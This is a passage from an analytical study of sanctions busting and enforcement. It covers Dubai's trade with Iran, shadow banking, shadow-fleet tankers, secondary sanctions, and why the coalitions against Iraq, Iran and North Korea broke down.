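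Aid costs the giver money, so it is much rarer. Early expects it only from a government that has a strong political motive, money to spare and no practical way to help the target through ordinary trade. The Soviet Union, Venezuela and Cold War China fit this description when they supported Cuba. China's later support does not quite fit, because it combined aid with profitable trade.

Early tested the theory on 96 American sanctions campaigns between 1950 and 2002. Almost 66 percent of them failed, and the failures lasted nearly nine years on average. In the book's opening chapters, *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, he counts a state as a trade-based buster if it is a major trading partner of the target and its trade with the target grows substantially after the sanctions begin. By this measure Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany undercut the American sanctions on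 South Africa between 1985 and 1991, although all four had limited sanctions of their own. West German and Japanese trade with South Africa rose at once, while British and Italian trade rose some years later. Busting does not always defeat sanctions, since South Africa ended apartheid anyway, though it may have delayed that outcome.

Across the 96 campaigns, even one trade-based buster sharply reduced the chance that sanctions would succeed. Extra foreign aid to the target also reduced that chance, and a sudden loss of aid raised it. Democratic American allies with large, competitive economies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, were the most likely to undercut sanctions through trade, while wealthy adversaries of the United States were the most likely to do so through aid.

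Early argues that allies can undercut sanctions because the United States hesitates to punish a country whose military help it wants. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of course notes, quotes his 2012 argument that allies cooperate when they lose little by it and use the alliance as cover when the profits are high. This would make the allies that matter most to a sanctions campaign the most likely to undercut it.

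The finding about allies may partly reflect economic size. American allies include many of the world's largest trading economies, and a measure based on large, growing trade will tend to pick out big economies whatever their alliances. Early tested political and commercial influences together, but they overlap so much that the result probably depends a good deal on the statistical model. A study by Elena McLean and Taehee Whang also casts doubt on how much damage busters do. It found that sanctions worked better when the target's existing main partners cut their trade, but found no effect when new main partners appeared. Early replies that their measures were fixed for each campaign and so missed changes over time. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that it matters a lot whether the target's existing partners stop trading with it.

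### Dubai and Iran

Dubai, the trading centre of the Emirates, lies across the Gulf from southern Iran and has a large Iranian merchant community. Early found that the Emirates' sanctions-busting trade with Iran sped up after they formed a defensive alliance with the United States in 1994. Each time the United States tightened its sanctions in the 1990s, the main effect seemed to be higher Emirati profits. American firms moved to Dubai to keep dealing with Iranian customers, and when Early visited in 2005 he saw rows of wooden cargo boats stacked with American goods bound for Iran.

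Much of this trade was legal in the Emirates, because American sanctions did not bind Emirati traders and UN sanctions covered far fewer goods. Other trade was plainly dangerous. The network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology, used Dubai as a hub for its deliveries to Iran.

A gold scheme in 2012 shows how Dubai could help Iran get around sanctions. Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, which Iran could not easily move abroad, so Iranians used the money to buy gold in Turkey. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July and drew bad publicity. In August, Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates jumped from $7 million to $1.9 billion, or 36 tonnes. Couriers carried most of the gold in their hand luggage, since Emirati customs let each visitor bring in up to 50 kilograms. At that limit, 36 tonnes would have taken 720 trips. The gold was then easy to ship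 to Iran, because more than 200 ships a day were leaving Dubai for Iranian ports.

The United States tightened its sanctions that same year. Dubai's leaders persuaded Abu Dhabi, the federal capital, to let the trade continue because the economy needed it, according to Mehran Haghirian, a researcher quoted in eNCA's *Iran's economic ties to Dubai hard to break despite war* (2026). By 2024 the Emirates supplied more than 30 percent of Iran's imports, worth $21 billion, and bought over $7 billion of its exports. Many of the goods going to Iran came from other countries, so Dubai stood to lose its traders' margins, port fees and bank charges, which would have been much less than $21 billion.

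The policy changed when Iran attacked the Emirates during the 2026 war. By May, according to Iran International's *Russia, UAE discuss Hormuz tensions and Iran-US talks*, the authorities were cancelling Iranians' visas and had expelled many middlemen whom they accused of helping Iran evade sanctions. On 18 August the government suspended all trade and financial dealings with Iran, a decision that The National's *UAE suspends trade and financial transactions with Iran* (2026) attributes to the threat from Tehran. Emirati officials said Iran had attacked seven of their ships that month. The attacks were not the only cause, since the United States had been pressing for such a step for weeks, but decades of earlier American pressure had not produced this result. In the repeated game, Iran's missiles raised the security benefit s for a government that had previously seen mostly the cost c.

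Some trade has continued despite the suspension. In September two Dubai wholesalers told AFP that they could no longer export to Iran but still received Iranian goods, notably through ports in Oman. If their experience is typical, the ban restricts Iran's imports more than its exports. Hindustan Times' *Trump's Plan to Squeeze Iran's Economy Will Live or Die in Dubai* reports that Emirati officials planned to tighten the ban in steps and wanted to keep some channels to Tehran open. Eric Alter, who heads a diplomatic academy in Abu Dhabi, said the government could close official banking and major port traffic but "cannot police every local partner, every free-zone or every small-vessel movement".

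Iranian business leaders now talk of moving the trade to Qatar's Hamad Port, and Iranian media have promoted Pakistan as an alternative. Early's theory predicts this, since a target that loses one trading hub can usually find another. The replacement will probably cost Iran more, because Dubai's merchants and banks attracted the trade as much as its harbour did.

### Payments without an Iranian name

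Iranian banks have little direct access to the international financial system, so Iran relies on shadow banking. Suppose a Chinese customer owes an Iranian exporter $10 million, and an Iranian importer owes a Turkish machine maker the same amount. An exchange house in Tehran controls front companies abroad. One in Hong Kong collects the money from the customer and sends it to another in Dubai, which pays the machine maker. The importer then pays the exporter in rials inside Iran. This settles both debts without money crossing Iran's border, and the foreign banks see only payments between trading companies.

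An official exchange centre in Iran matches exporters who have foreign currency with importers who need it. Israel National News' *Trump administration targets Iran's financial lifeline with new sanctions* reports that, according to the US Treasury, the centre handles tens of billions of dollars in trade a year. Iranian banks also use management firms called *rahbar* companies, which together run thousands of shell companies.

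The best public data come from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. Its *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) examined reports from American banks on 2,027 transfers made in 2024, each worth at least $500,000 and possibly linked to Iran. The transfers totaled about $9 billion. Companies in the Emirates, nearly all of them in Dubai, received 62 percent of the money. Hong Kong companies sent 49 percent, mostly from accounts in mainland China. Just 166 companies with links to Iran accounted for 95 percent of the activity.

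The network is harder to break than that concentration suggests, because many of the companies were new and had almost no business of their own, so Iran could replace them cheaply. A bank supervisor might do better to watch the banks that serve them. American investigators allege that the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr handled about $1.8 billion for 103 suspect companies between January 2024 and June 2026, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran*.

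The $9 billion figure is a poor measure of Iran's income. The data can include attempted payments and can count the same dollar twice as it moves between shell companies. They also omit payments that American banks did not notice and payments in other currencies that never passed through an American bank. This last gap is large because Iran often receives yuan for its oil.

The Treasury later estimated $14.7 billion for January 2025 to August 2026, or $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024. Meanwhile, the United States had blacklisted more than a thousand people, firms, ships and aircraft linked to Iran. The similar monthly figures suggest but do not prove that the network withstood the pressure. Banks may have become better at spotting the payments, which would hide a fall, or Iran may have moved more of its business into yuan, which would hide a rise.

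### A tanker's journey and who could stop it

Most of Iran's exported oil goes to small independent refineries in China, known as teapots. It travels in a shadow fleet of tankers that carry sanctioned oil under concealed ownership, identity or location. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* describes the usual methods. A tanker loads oil in Iran and transfers it at sea to a second ship, which delivers it to China. The ships are old, their owners use other companies to hide their identities, and the ships switch to the flags of countries that supervise shipping loosely. Crews turn off the tracking device and may paint over the ship's identity number.

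| Method | Who could act | Why they often don't |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns the ship and others manage or charter it, often from different countries | Company registries and bank supervisors in those countries | Many registries do not check who really owns a company, and a new company costs little |
| The owner changes the ship's flag | The flag state, which can strike the ship off its register | It earns fees from shipowners, and the owner can register elsewhere |
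| The crew switches off the position signal or sends a false one | The flag state, which must see that its ships carry transponders | Captains may switch them off for safety, and proving a false signal usually takes satellite images |
| Two ships transfer oil at sea | Both flag states, or a coastal state within 12 nautical miles of its shore | Crews meet farther out, where a foreign navy generally needs the flag state's consent to board |
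| The seller relabels the cargo as another country's oil | Customs and port officers where the ship unloads | The papers look correct, and the government may want the cheap oil |

Chinese customs officers are in the best position to stop Iranian crude, because every barrel sold to a Chinese refinery has to come ashore. But the UN resolutions on Iran never limited its oil sales, and China does not accept American sanctions as binding, so an officer who lets the crude in is following Chinese policy. By contrast, China and Russia both voted for the UN limit on North Korea's fuel imports.

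The Emirates could also do more at the first stage, since Emirati companies own or manage many of the tankers in Iran's trade. Weak enforcement is common well beyond the Gulf. Early and Peterson (2021), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, observe that few governments invest much in enforcing sanctions, and give this as a main reason why the large sanctions datasets lack information on enforcement.

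### How much oil gets through

The UN limits North Korea's imports of refined fuel to 500,000 barrels a year, a quarter of what one large crude tanker carries, so a few dozen trips by small tankers can break the limit. Monitors estimate deliveries by counting the ships that call at North Korean or Russian ports, looking up how much each can hold and estimating how full it was. In November 2024 the Open Source Centre estimated from satellite images that North Korean tankers had collected more than a million barrels from a Russian terminal in 43 visits since March. Even if the ships had carried half that much, they would have taken the whole year's allowance in eight months, not counting any fuel from China.

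Iran's exports were far larger. Most estimates for 2025, the last full year before the American naval blockade, were around 1.5 million barrels a day. Chinese customs statistics do not show these Iranian shipments, but they show more crude arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia produces, which is strong evidence of relabelling. Commercial tracking firms such as Kpler and Vortexa estimate the trade from transponder signals, satellite images, port reports and how low tankers sit in the water, which indicates whether they are loaded.

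The firms' estimates can differ widely over short periods. Vortexa put China's imports of Iranian oil at more than 1.8 million barrels a day for the first 20 days of June 2025, while Kpler's average for the month up to 27 June was about 1.46 million. One cargo of two million barrels adds 100,000 barrels a day to a 20-day average, so three or four tankers that one firm counted as delivered and the other did not would explain the whole difference. Yearly averages are more reliable because a late ship affects them less, but both firms still have to guess the origin of oil from ships that stopped broadcasting their positions.

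### What a discount buys

Suppose Iran sells its crude at $6 a barrel below the market price. On a cargo of two million barrels, the buyer saves $12 million. If the market price is $70, the buyer pays $128 million for oil worth $140 million. Let the extra freight, insurance and brokers' fees come to $4 million, which leaves a gain of $8 million if the cargo arrives. If a navy or a court seizes it, the buyer loses the purchase price and the extra costs, $132 million in all. With p as the chance of seizure, the purchase pays on average as long as

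8(1 − p) ≥ 132p, or p ≤ 8/140.

The average purchase becomes unprofitable if governments seize more than about 5.7 percent of cargoes. At 1.5 million barrels a day, Iran fills about 270 two-million-barrel cargoes a year, so governments would have to seize about 16 of them. Before the blockade, they seized far fewer.

The result depends heavily on who bears the risk. If the buyer pays only on delivery, a seizure costs it very little and the discount is nearly all profit. Iran then bears the risk, but it would still rather ship the oil than leave it unsold, even with a fairly high chance of seizure. The discount costs Iran less than 9 percent of the oil's market value, and paying the extra $4 million as well would bring the loss to a little over 11 percent. Sanctions that cost Iran only this much reduce its income but don't give it a strong reason to stop enriching uranium.

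### Why evasion gets cheaper with practice

The first shipments are expensive because somebody has to buy the ships, set up the companies and find a bank with lax checks. Suppose an old tanker costs $30 million, will last for 30 more voyages and costs $2 million a voyage to run. The owner will buy it only if each voyage earns at least $3 million. After that, any fee above $2 million is better than leaving the ship idle, unless another buyer would pay a good price for it. Sanctions that would have prevented the purchase may therefore fail to stop the ship from sailing, which is a good reason to enforce strictly at the start, when the network is still small.

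As part of this investment, shipping companies in the network sent about $93 million to law firms' accounts in 2024 to buy oil tankers, according to FinCEN's data. Brokers and exchange houses require similar investment. Once a broker has found a reliable refinery in China and a cooperative bank in Dubai, the broker can arrange the next cargo with a few messages. The exchange house can use the same front companies for copper, petrochemicals and machine parts.

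These people also gain an interest in keeping the sanctions. If the United States lifted them, Iran could sell to any refinery at the market price, and the teapots would lose the $12 million they save on each cargo. Owners of old tankers would have to compete with better ships. Exchange houses would lose much of their business to ordinary banks. Dubai's merchants are a more mixed group, since legal trade with Iran might grow enough to make up for smaller margins.

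Evasion does not keep getting cheaper. A naval blockade can stop a tanker even if its owner has hidden the paperwork well, and *'Iran's Leaders Are Panicking'* (Klein, 2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, Iran has loaded no oil for export since August 2026. Secrecy also costs Iran money. The Treasury accuses middlemen of keeping billions of dollars from earlier oil sales. The Treasury has a clear motive to spread distrust between Iran and its brokers, but the accusation is plausible because Iran can hardly sue over payments it disguised as someone else's.

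## Secondary sanctions in place of agreement

China does not accept American sanctions on Iran, so its customs officers let Iranian oil ashore. The United States cannot order them to stop it, but it can penalise the refinery that buys the oil, the bank that handles the payment and the company that owns the tanker. These penalties on foreigners are called secondary sanctions. The United States has used them since 1996 to keep firms out of Iran when their own governments would not. In 2026 it used them more widely than ever, but it was also blockading Iran's ports, so the collapse of Iran's oil exports that year is weak evidence of what the sanctions achieved.

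### Why a multinational leaves and a small refiner stays

A foreign bank that makes payments in dollars usually needs a correspondent account at an American bank, through which its customers' dollars pass. The US Treasury can order American banks to close that account. It can also blacklist a company, after which Americans may not deal with the company and most international banks won't either. Even a company that has broken no law in its own country therefore has to choose between its Iranian business and any business that needs dollars.

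Suppose a firm earns c a year from Iranian business and D a year from business that needs the dollar system, and puts the yearly chance of an American cut-off at q. By staying in Iran it gains c and expects to lose qD, so it leaves if qD is larger than c. The figures here are invented:

| Firm | Earnings from Iranian business (c) | Earnings that need dollars (D) | Chance of a cut-off above which leaving pays |
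|---|---|---|---|
| European multinational | $300 million | $12 billion | 2.5% |
| Large Chinese refiner with foreign loans and exports | $400 million | $1 billion | 40% |
| Small Chinese refiner that sells only at home | $131 million | Nothing | Leaving never pays |

The small refiner buys 60,000 barrels of Iranian crude a day at $6 below the market price, which saves it $131 million a year, and it sells all its fuel for yuan. Even if it were certain to be sanctioned, it would keep buying as long as some Chinese bank kept its accounts open and some tanker would deliver.

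In the repeated game, a government enforces sanctions to gain the security benefit s. These firms do not take s into account, so secondary sanctions can work even where the government wants the trade to continue. But secondary sanctions also change which firms trade. China's state-owned oil majors do not rely on cheap Iranian crude, according to The National's *US sanctions add pressure to China's Iranian oil trade* (2026). Most of that crude goes to small refiners known as teapots. Once the firms with dollar business have left, further penalties fall on firms that have little to lose.

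### The law of 1996 and Europe's answer

The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of August 1996 threatened foreign companies with penalties if they invested more than $40 million a year in Iranian oil and gas, a threshold that soon fell to $20 million. The president had to impose at least two of six penalties, which included bans on large loans from American banks and on contracts with the US government.

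The European Union replied that November with a blocking law, which forbids a country's firms to obey another country's sanctions. The EU's law also stops courts in the EU from enforcing judgments based on the American laws it lists, and lets firms sue for losses those laws cause them.

In 1997 the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners signed a $2 billion contract to develop Iran's South Pars gas field. The Clinton administration waived the penalties in May 1998 in return for closer European cooperation on keeping weapons technology from Iran. The United States did not penalise any company under the act until 2010, so q, in the notation above, was close to zero. European firms could ignore the act in those years, probably more because Washington did not want a trade war with its allies than because of the blocking law.

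### Banks and oil buyers, 2010 to 2013

In July 2010 Congress shifted the focus of its secondary sanctions from investors to banks, which every exporter needs. A foreign bank that handled a significant payment for a blacklisted Iranian bank could lose its U.S. correspondent accounts, and few large banks thought Iranian fees were worth that risk. Two years later the Treasury cut off Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for Iranian banks. Kunlun had little dollar business to lose and kept handling Chinese payments to Iran for years.

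A law of December 2011 extended the threat to banks that paid Iran's central bank for oil. Congress exempted the banks of any country that had significantly reduced its purchases, and the State Department reviewed each exemption every 180 days. China and India would probably have refused if Congress had demanded an immediate end to purchases. Twenty countries qualified for exemptions in 2012, including China, India and Japan. From February 2013, buyers also had to keep Iran's oil money in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend it mainly on local goods. This gave Chinese and Indian exporters a customer that had few other places to spend the money, which made enforcement easier for their governments.

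Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013. The European Union's embargo, which began in July 2012, accounts for about 600,000 barrels a day of the fall, so secondary sanctions explain at most a little over half of it. Most of the governments that cooperated with the secondary sanctions also agreed at the time that Iran's nuclear programme needed restraining, so they did not cooperate only out of fear of American penalties.

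### European firms after 2018

When the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, European governments wanted their firms to stay in Iran. The European Commission updated the blocking law that August to cover the restored American sanctions, but the firms left anyway. Total gave up a new project at South Pars, on which it had spent less than €40 million. It had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. Maersk, Siemens and Peugeot's parent company also stopped or wound down their business in Iran.

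The blocking law was far too weak to change that choice. Germany's maximum fine for obeying the American sanctions was €500,000. Without a fine, leaving would be more profitable for the multinational in the table if the chance of a cut-off were above 2.5 percent. If the company were sure to be fined the maximum for leaving, that threshold would rise to only about 2.505 percent.

A firm could also claim that it had left for another reason. In late 2018 a German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a firm need not give reasons for ending a contract, but must prove another motive if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American law. Even then, courts must weigh the losses the firm would suffer by staying, and the Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

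In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a payment company in Paris called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. They meant it to pair debts, as Iranian exchange houses do. A European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European drug company for medicine sold to Iran, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower.

Pairing needs trade in both directions, and Europe had bought little from Iran except oil. European imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to under €1 billion in 2019. INSTEX did not handle oil, because any refiner that bought Iranian oil would have risked American penalties. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing further deals. Iran had complained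 that INSTEX was of little use without oil money. Both complaints have some merit, but a payment company could not have helped much, because its users would still have risked losing American customers and lenders.

### China's refiners and the order of 2 May

The United States began blacklisting teapot refineries in March 2025 with Luqing Petrochemical and its chief executive, Wang Xueqing. The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet* announced sanctions on a fifth refinery, Hengli in Dalian, in spring 2026. The Treasury called Hengli China's second-largest teapot and accused it of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil, some of it from the oil-sales arm of Iran's armed forces. In April the Treasury also warned banks worldwide about dealing with teapots.

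On 2 May China's Commerce Ministry barred Chinese firms from complying with the American sanctions on all five refineries. Republic World's *China Issues First Formal Blocking Measure Against US Curbs On ‘Teapot’ Refineries* describes this as the first use of China's blocking rules, which date from 2021. The ministry argued that the sanctions improperly restricted normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries.

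China's order is less demanding of firms than the European law was. Europe wanted companies to keep doing business in Iran, where many had only modest sales, while China wants its banks and suppliers to keep serving refineries at home. The Chinese government owns the country's largest banks and can instruct them directly, so it does not have to rely on fines. Banks still risk losing their correspondent accounts in New York if they obey the order, and they break Chinese law if they close a refinery's account. Smaller banks without dollar business could take over the refineries' accounts, as Kunlun did with Iranian payments after 2012.

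### Operation Economic Outcast

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a much broader campaign on 24 August 2026, promising in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* to cut every economic lifeline "until Tehran stands alone". The Treasury blacklisted nearly 60 people, companies and ships that day. It also gave itself the power to penalise any foreigner working in five more sectors of Iran's economy: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. Every country would get a deadline to shut down the Iranian business that American officials had identified there, and the Treasury would act against countries that missed it.

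The announcement included no measures against major Chinese banks. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London think tank, told The National that this omission mattered as much as the measures, and that China could go on importing Iranian oil "with relatively little disruption". Raufoglu reported in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* that American sanctions experts thought the campaign could work only if Washington acted on its threats. China's foreign ministry said it would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests. Rao (2026) reported in *China, Iran shrug off US threats of economic war* that both countries largely dismissed the threat.

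A large Chinese bank has far more dollar business than Total ever had, so even a small chance of a cut-off should make it leave Iranian trade. But the same bank handles payments for American importers and exporters, and cutting it off suddenly could disrupt markets well outside China. Everyone involved knows this, which lowers q, the chance of a cut-off. Martin's work on credibility suggests that a coalition leader makes its threats credible by accepting losses itself, and the United States avoided the largest of those losses by sparing the banks.

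On 18 September President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. Most of it concerns Russia, and it authorises tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the main buyers of Russian energy but leaves the president wide discretion over whom to penalise, according to Mondaq's *New U.S. Sanctions Targeting Russia And Iran*. For Iran, it extends the 1996 law by five years. *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law* (Ruthven, 2026) describes this as locking in measures until 2031.

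Free Press Journal's *Trump Signs Russia-Iran Sanctions Act* reports that the Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 11 and the House by 262 to 159. These votes are a poor measure of American fatigue with Iran sanctions because members were also voting on measures against Russia. According to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026), three House Democrats objected that the act would greatly expand the president's tariff powers without requiring sanctions on Russia.

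China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that it opposed sanctions without UN authorisation and reserved the right to protect Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). The ministry also asked for dialogue and stable trade relations.

### What the blockade stopped

The US Navy began stopping ships on their way to and from Iranian ports on 13 April 2026. The United States lifted the blockade early in the summer, after a preliminary deal with Iran, and restored it on 14 July when the deal collapsed. The exports fell when the navy acted. The table combines estimates by the tracking firms Vortexa and Kpler, from Gulf News' *Iran oil exports collapse*, with those of another tracker, Windward, from MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September*:

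| Period in 2026 | American measures in force | Iranian crude, barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sanctions on refineries and ships | Nearly 1.9 million exported (Vortexa) |
| May | Sanctions and the blockade | 209,000 (Vortexa) or 260,000 (Kpler) exported |
| 27 July to 17 September | Sanctions and the blockade, with Economic Outcast from 24 August | About 113,000 loaded by tankers with transponders on (Windward) |
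| 18 September to early November | The same | No loading visible (Windward) |

Sanctions on refineries had done little to reduce China's imports of Iranian oil before the blockade. Kpler estimated these imports at 1.1 million barrels a day in May, the lowest since January 2025. They had been higher in each of the previous fifteen months, while the United States was blacklisting one teapot refinery after another.

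Chinese refiners were evidently still willing to buy Iranian oil after the sanctions on Hengli. In May, Iran exported about a quarter of a million barrels a day, while China imported over a million because tankers already at sea kept delivering. Iran's stock of floating oil shrank by about 43 million barrels between late April and early June, or roughly a million a day. Chinese refiners had cut back somewhat, but Gulf News attributes that to thin profit margins and full fuel tanks.

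By 8 October, when the Treasury blacklisted 17 more tankers, Iran had only about 20 million barrels left on ships outside the blockade. *US imposes fresh sanctions on Iran's shadow fleet* (Gardner and Psaledakis, 2026) paraphrases an official as saying that Iran had stopped loading because of "the blockade and sanctions". Brett Erickson, a risk consultant, called the blacklisting "economic warfare conducted in the rearview mirror", since Iran had already delivered nearly all its oil at sea. In its announcement, the Treasury itself credited the blockade with sharply reducing shipments, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran's Oil Trade Faces Fresh US Pressure As Treasury Targets 'Shadow Fleet'*.

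On 20 November the Treasury went further, stating in *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector* that Iran had no oil at sea outside the blockade and had loaded none since the operation began on 24 August. Windward's data contradict the claim about loading, since they show the last visible loading around 17 September. The Treasury may have meant only oil that got past the blockade. Kpler recorded no Iranian crude exports in September, the first such month since it began tracking them in 2013, according to World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026). The claim about oil at sea is plausible, because most of the roughly 9.6 million barrels that Windward could still see on Iran-linked tankers in Asia and the Indian Ocean in early November was already on its way to China.

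Windward's evidence has a large gap because 22 of the 47 Iran-linked tankers in the Gulf had switched off their transponders. Satellite images showed none of these ships at the loading terminals on Kharg Island between 18 September and 1 November, though a tanker could have loaded between satellite passes. If none did, Iran may have been storing oil onshore or shutting down wells. Its acting oil minister maintained at the end of November that production was stable.

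In early December, large crude tankers were still not getting through the U.S. blockade, but smaller cargoes were. Hindustan Times' *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*, a Wall Street Journal report, counts over 180 shipments of cooking gas, fuel oil, bitumen and other products, worth about $1 billion, compared with the $48 billion Iran earned from crude and condensate in 2025. At least 71 of the shipments went to the Emirates, some perhaps before the Emirati trade ban of August. Many of the ships were already on the American blacklist but could still trade because a port was willing to receive them, while large crude tankers had to get past the navy.

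The teapots have turned to Iraqi oil. Bloomberg's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil* reports that Mercuria, a Swiss trading company, recently sold up to 20 million barrels of it to at least eight independent refiners. In November they were paying $11 to $13 a barrel above the Brent benchmark for crude from Basra, and Russian oil cost even more. They stopped buying from Iran because the cargoes stopped arriving, and they would probably return to Iranian oil if the blockade ended and Iran again offered a discount.

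### Holding firms in line or spending American influence

Supporters of secondary sanctions can point to 2018, when European companies left Iran against the wishes of their own governments. The United States had almost no diplomatic coalition, yet these companies enforced its policy more strictly than most allied governments had in the 1990s. Banks even refused legal payments for medicine. Secondary sanctions still affect China too, since its state-owned oil companies leave most Iranian crude to the small independent refineries known as teapots.

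The objection to secondary sanctions is that each use makes the next coalition harder to build. Jacob Lew, President Obama's Treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overuse of financial sanctions would push business towards other currencies and financial systems. China already pays Iran for oil largely in yuan. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, Iran's central bank also uses bonds from its official exchange centre to support trade in yuan and roubles. The payments are small by world standards, but the bankers and traders who handle them now know how to do business without dollars.

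The wider evidence that the dollar is losing ground is weak. Its share of central-bank reserves has fallen from about 70 percent in 2000 to a little under 60, but the decline began long before the large sanctions campaigns against Iran. Even Iran's shadow bankers still send payments through American banks, which they would be unlikely to do if yuan worked equally well.

European goodwill also recovered. Britain, France and Germany resisted American policy in 2018, built INSTEX, and opposed the American snapback attempt in 2020. In 2025 they triggered snapback themselves. The Treasury now counts the European Union and Britain among its partners in Economic Outcast, according to Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector*. Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium probably mattered more to the three governments than their earlier quarrel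 with Washington.

The objection is much stronger in China's case. In 2010 China voted for sanctions on Iran after American officials helped protect China's oil supply. By 2026 it had ordered its firms to disobey American sanctions, and it could not easily tell the same banks and refineries to obey similar rules if it later changed its mind about Iran. The United States has also not shown that it would cut off a major Chinese bank. Doing so might end most of that bank's Iranian business within days, but it would give every other large Chinese bank an urgent reason to prepare to operate without dollars.

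## When the three coalitions broke, and why

The United States relies on secondary sanctions against Iran partly because Russia and China refuse to enforce UN sanctions they once voted for. Governments also left the coalitions against Iraq and North Korea, though after very different lengths of time.

| Coalition | Peak of agreement | First open dissent | First lasting loss of enforcement | Event before the loss | Who defected |
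|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | August 1990 | March 1994 | Mid-2000, on oil and flights | American and British bombing, December 1998 | Syria and Turkey on oil; Russia and France on flights |
| Iran | December 2006 | June 2010 | September 2025, as soon as the sanctions returned | American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, May 2018; invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Russia and China |
| North Korea (China) | December 2017 | July 2018 | By November 2018, on labour, smuggling and fuel | Kim Jong Un's summits with Xi and Trump, first half of 2018 | China |
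| North Korea (Russia) | December 2017 | July 2018 | September 2023, on arms | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Russia |

Some of these dates are debatable. The table leaves out Jordan because the sanctions committee knew about its purchases of Iraqi oil and let them continue. If Jordan counts as a defector, the Iraq embargo had a large gap within a year. Iran's row includes almost ten years when the UN sanctions were not in force. Before the 2015 deal, no permanent member had openly stopped enforcing them.

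### Fatigue, realignment and the lost goal

If sanctions fatigue broke the coalitions, enforcement should have declined gradually as losses added up, and the states that lost most should have relaxed enforcement first. If the cause was realignment, a change in a government's alliances or enemies, that government should have broken with the coalition suddenly after an outside event, even if it lost little by enforcing. A third explanation is that the sanctions no longer had an attainable goal. Once the target cannot earn relief by complying, other governments see little point in continuing, and a credible offer of relief to the target should bring some of them back.

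Iraq comes closest to the pattern of fatigue. Over six years, dissent grew from a failed joint statement to abstentions and then to unauthorised flights. But the Council unanimously condemned Iraq twice in late 1998, and it unanimously agreed on a reform in May 2002, almost twelve years into the embargo. If fatigue alone had weakened the coalition, its unity should not have recovered like this.

Fatigue explains the other campaigns less well. Enforcement against Iran grew stricter between 2006 and 2013, and by 2025 Russia and China could hardly have been tired of UN sanctions that nobody had applied for almost ten years. China loosened controls on North Korea within a year of the harshest measures, too soon for losses to have built up. It may have found the new measures too expensive from the start, as Jordan did with the Iraqi oil ban, but that isn't fatigue. Drezner's finding that old sanctions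 are about as likely to end as newer ones also counts against fatigue, although it covers only formal endings.

Realignment best explains Russia's conduct. Russia turned against the North Korea panel only after it had begun buying North Korean shells, and it rejected the restored sanctions on Iran 18 months after vetoing the panel. The North Korea campaign was over 17 years old and the Iran campaign had just restarted, so age cannot explain why Russia turned against both. But the invasion of Ukraine did not break the North Korea coalition by itself, since Russia still supported the panel 13 months after invading.

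China fits less neatly because, although it vetoed new sanctions on North Korea three months after the invasion of Ukraine, it had proposed easing the old ones in 2019. In Iraq's case, the bombing of December 1998 came too late to have started the split. Kapoor's *The limits of sanctions in a multipolar era* describes a slower realignment, in which China's rise and new trade and payment networks gradually give sanctioned states alternatives, but he gives no dates to check against the table.

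The Iraq case gives good support to the idea that sanctions coalitions weaken when they lose an attainable goal. The abstentions of October 1997 followed the American demand for a new government. The open dispute of 1994 came before that demand, though it was already about what Iraq had to do to earn relief. The agreement of May 2002 is harder to explain, because the Security Council reunited without making it any clearer how Iraq could get the sanctions lifted.

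Iran also lost sanctions relief in 2018 while it was complying, but Europe's 2025 offer to postpone snapback did not persuade Russia or China. North Korea paused its long-range tests and got no relief either, but its prospects for relief did not change between 2023, when Russia voted for the panel, and a year later, when Russia vetoed it.

These explanations can also work together. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9, a government that gives up trade worth 4 a year keeps enforcing until the value it puts on security falls below about 4.4. If its yearly cost has risen to 8, it leaves when that value falls below 8.9. After years of rising costs, a minor outside event can therefore cause a sudden break. Separating the two causes requires knowing how much each government was losing just before the event. Russia was losing little by enforcing the North Korea sanctions before 2023, so fatigue doesn't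 help explain that break. For Iraq, the evidence doesn't separate the two causes.

The three cases also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the United States led all three campaigns and Russia defected from all three. Every coalition in the table weakened, so the table can't show what a durable coalition does differently.

### Libya and the African deadline of 1998

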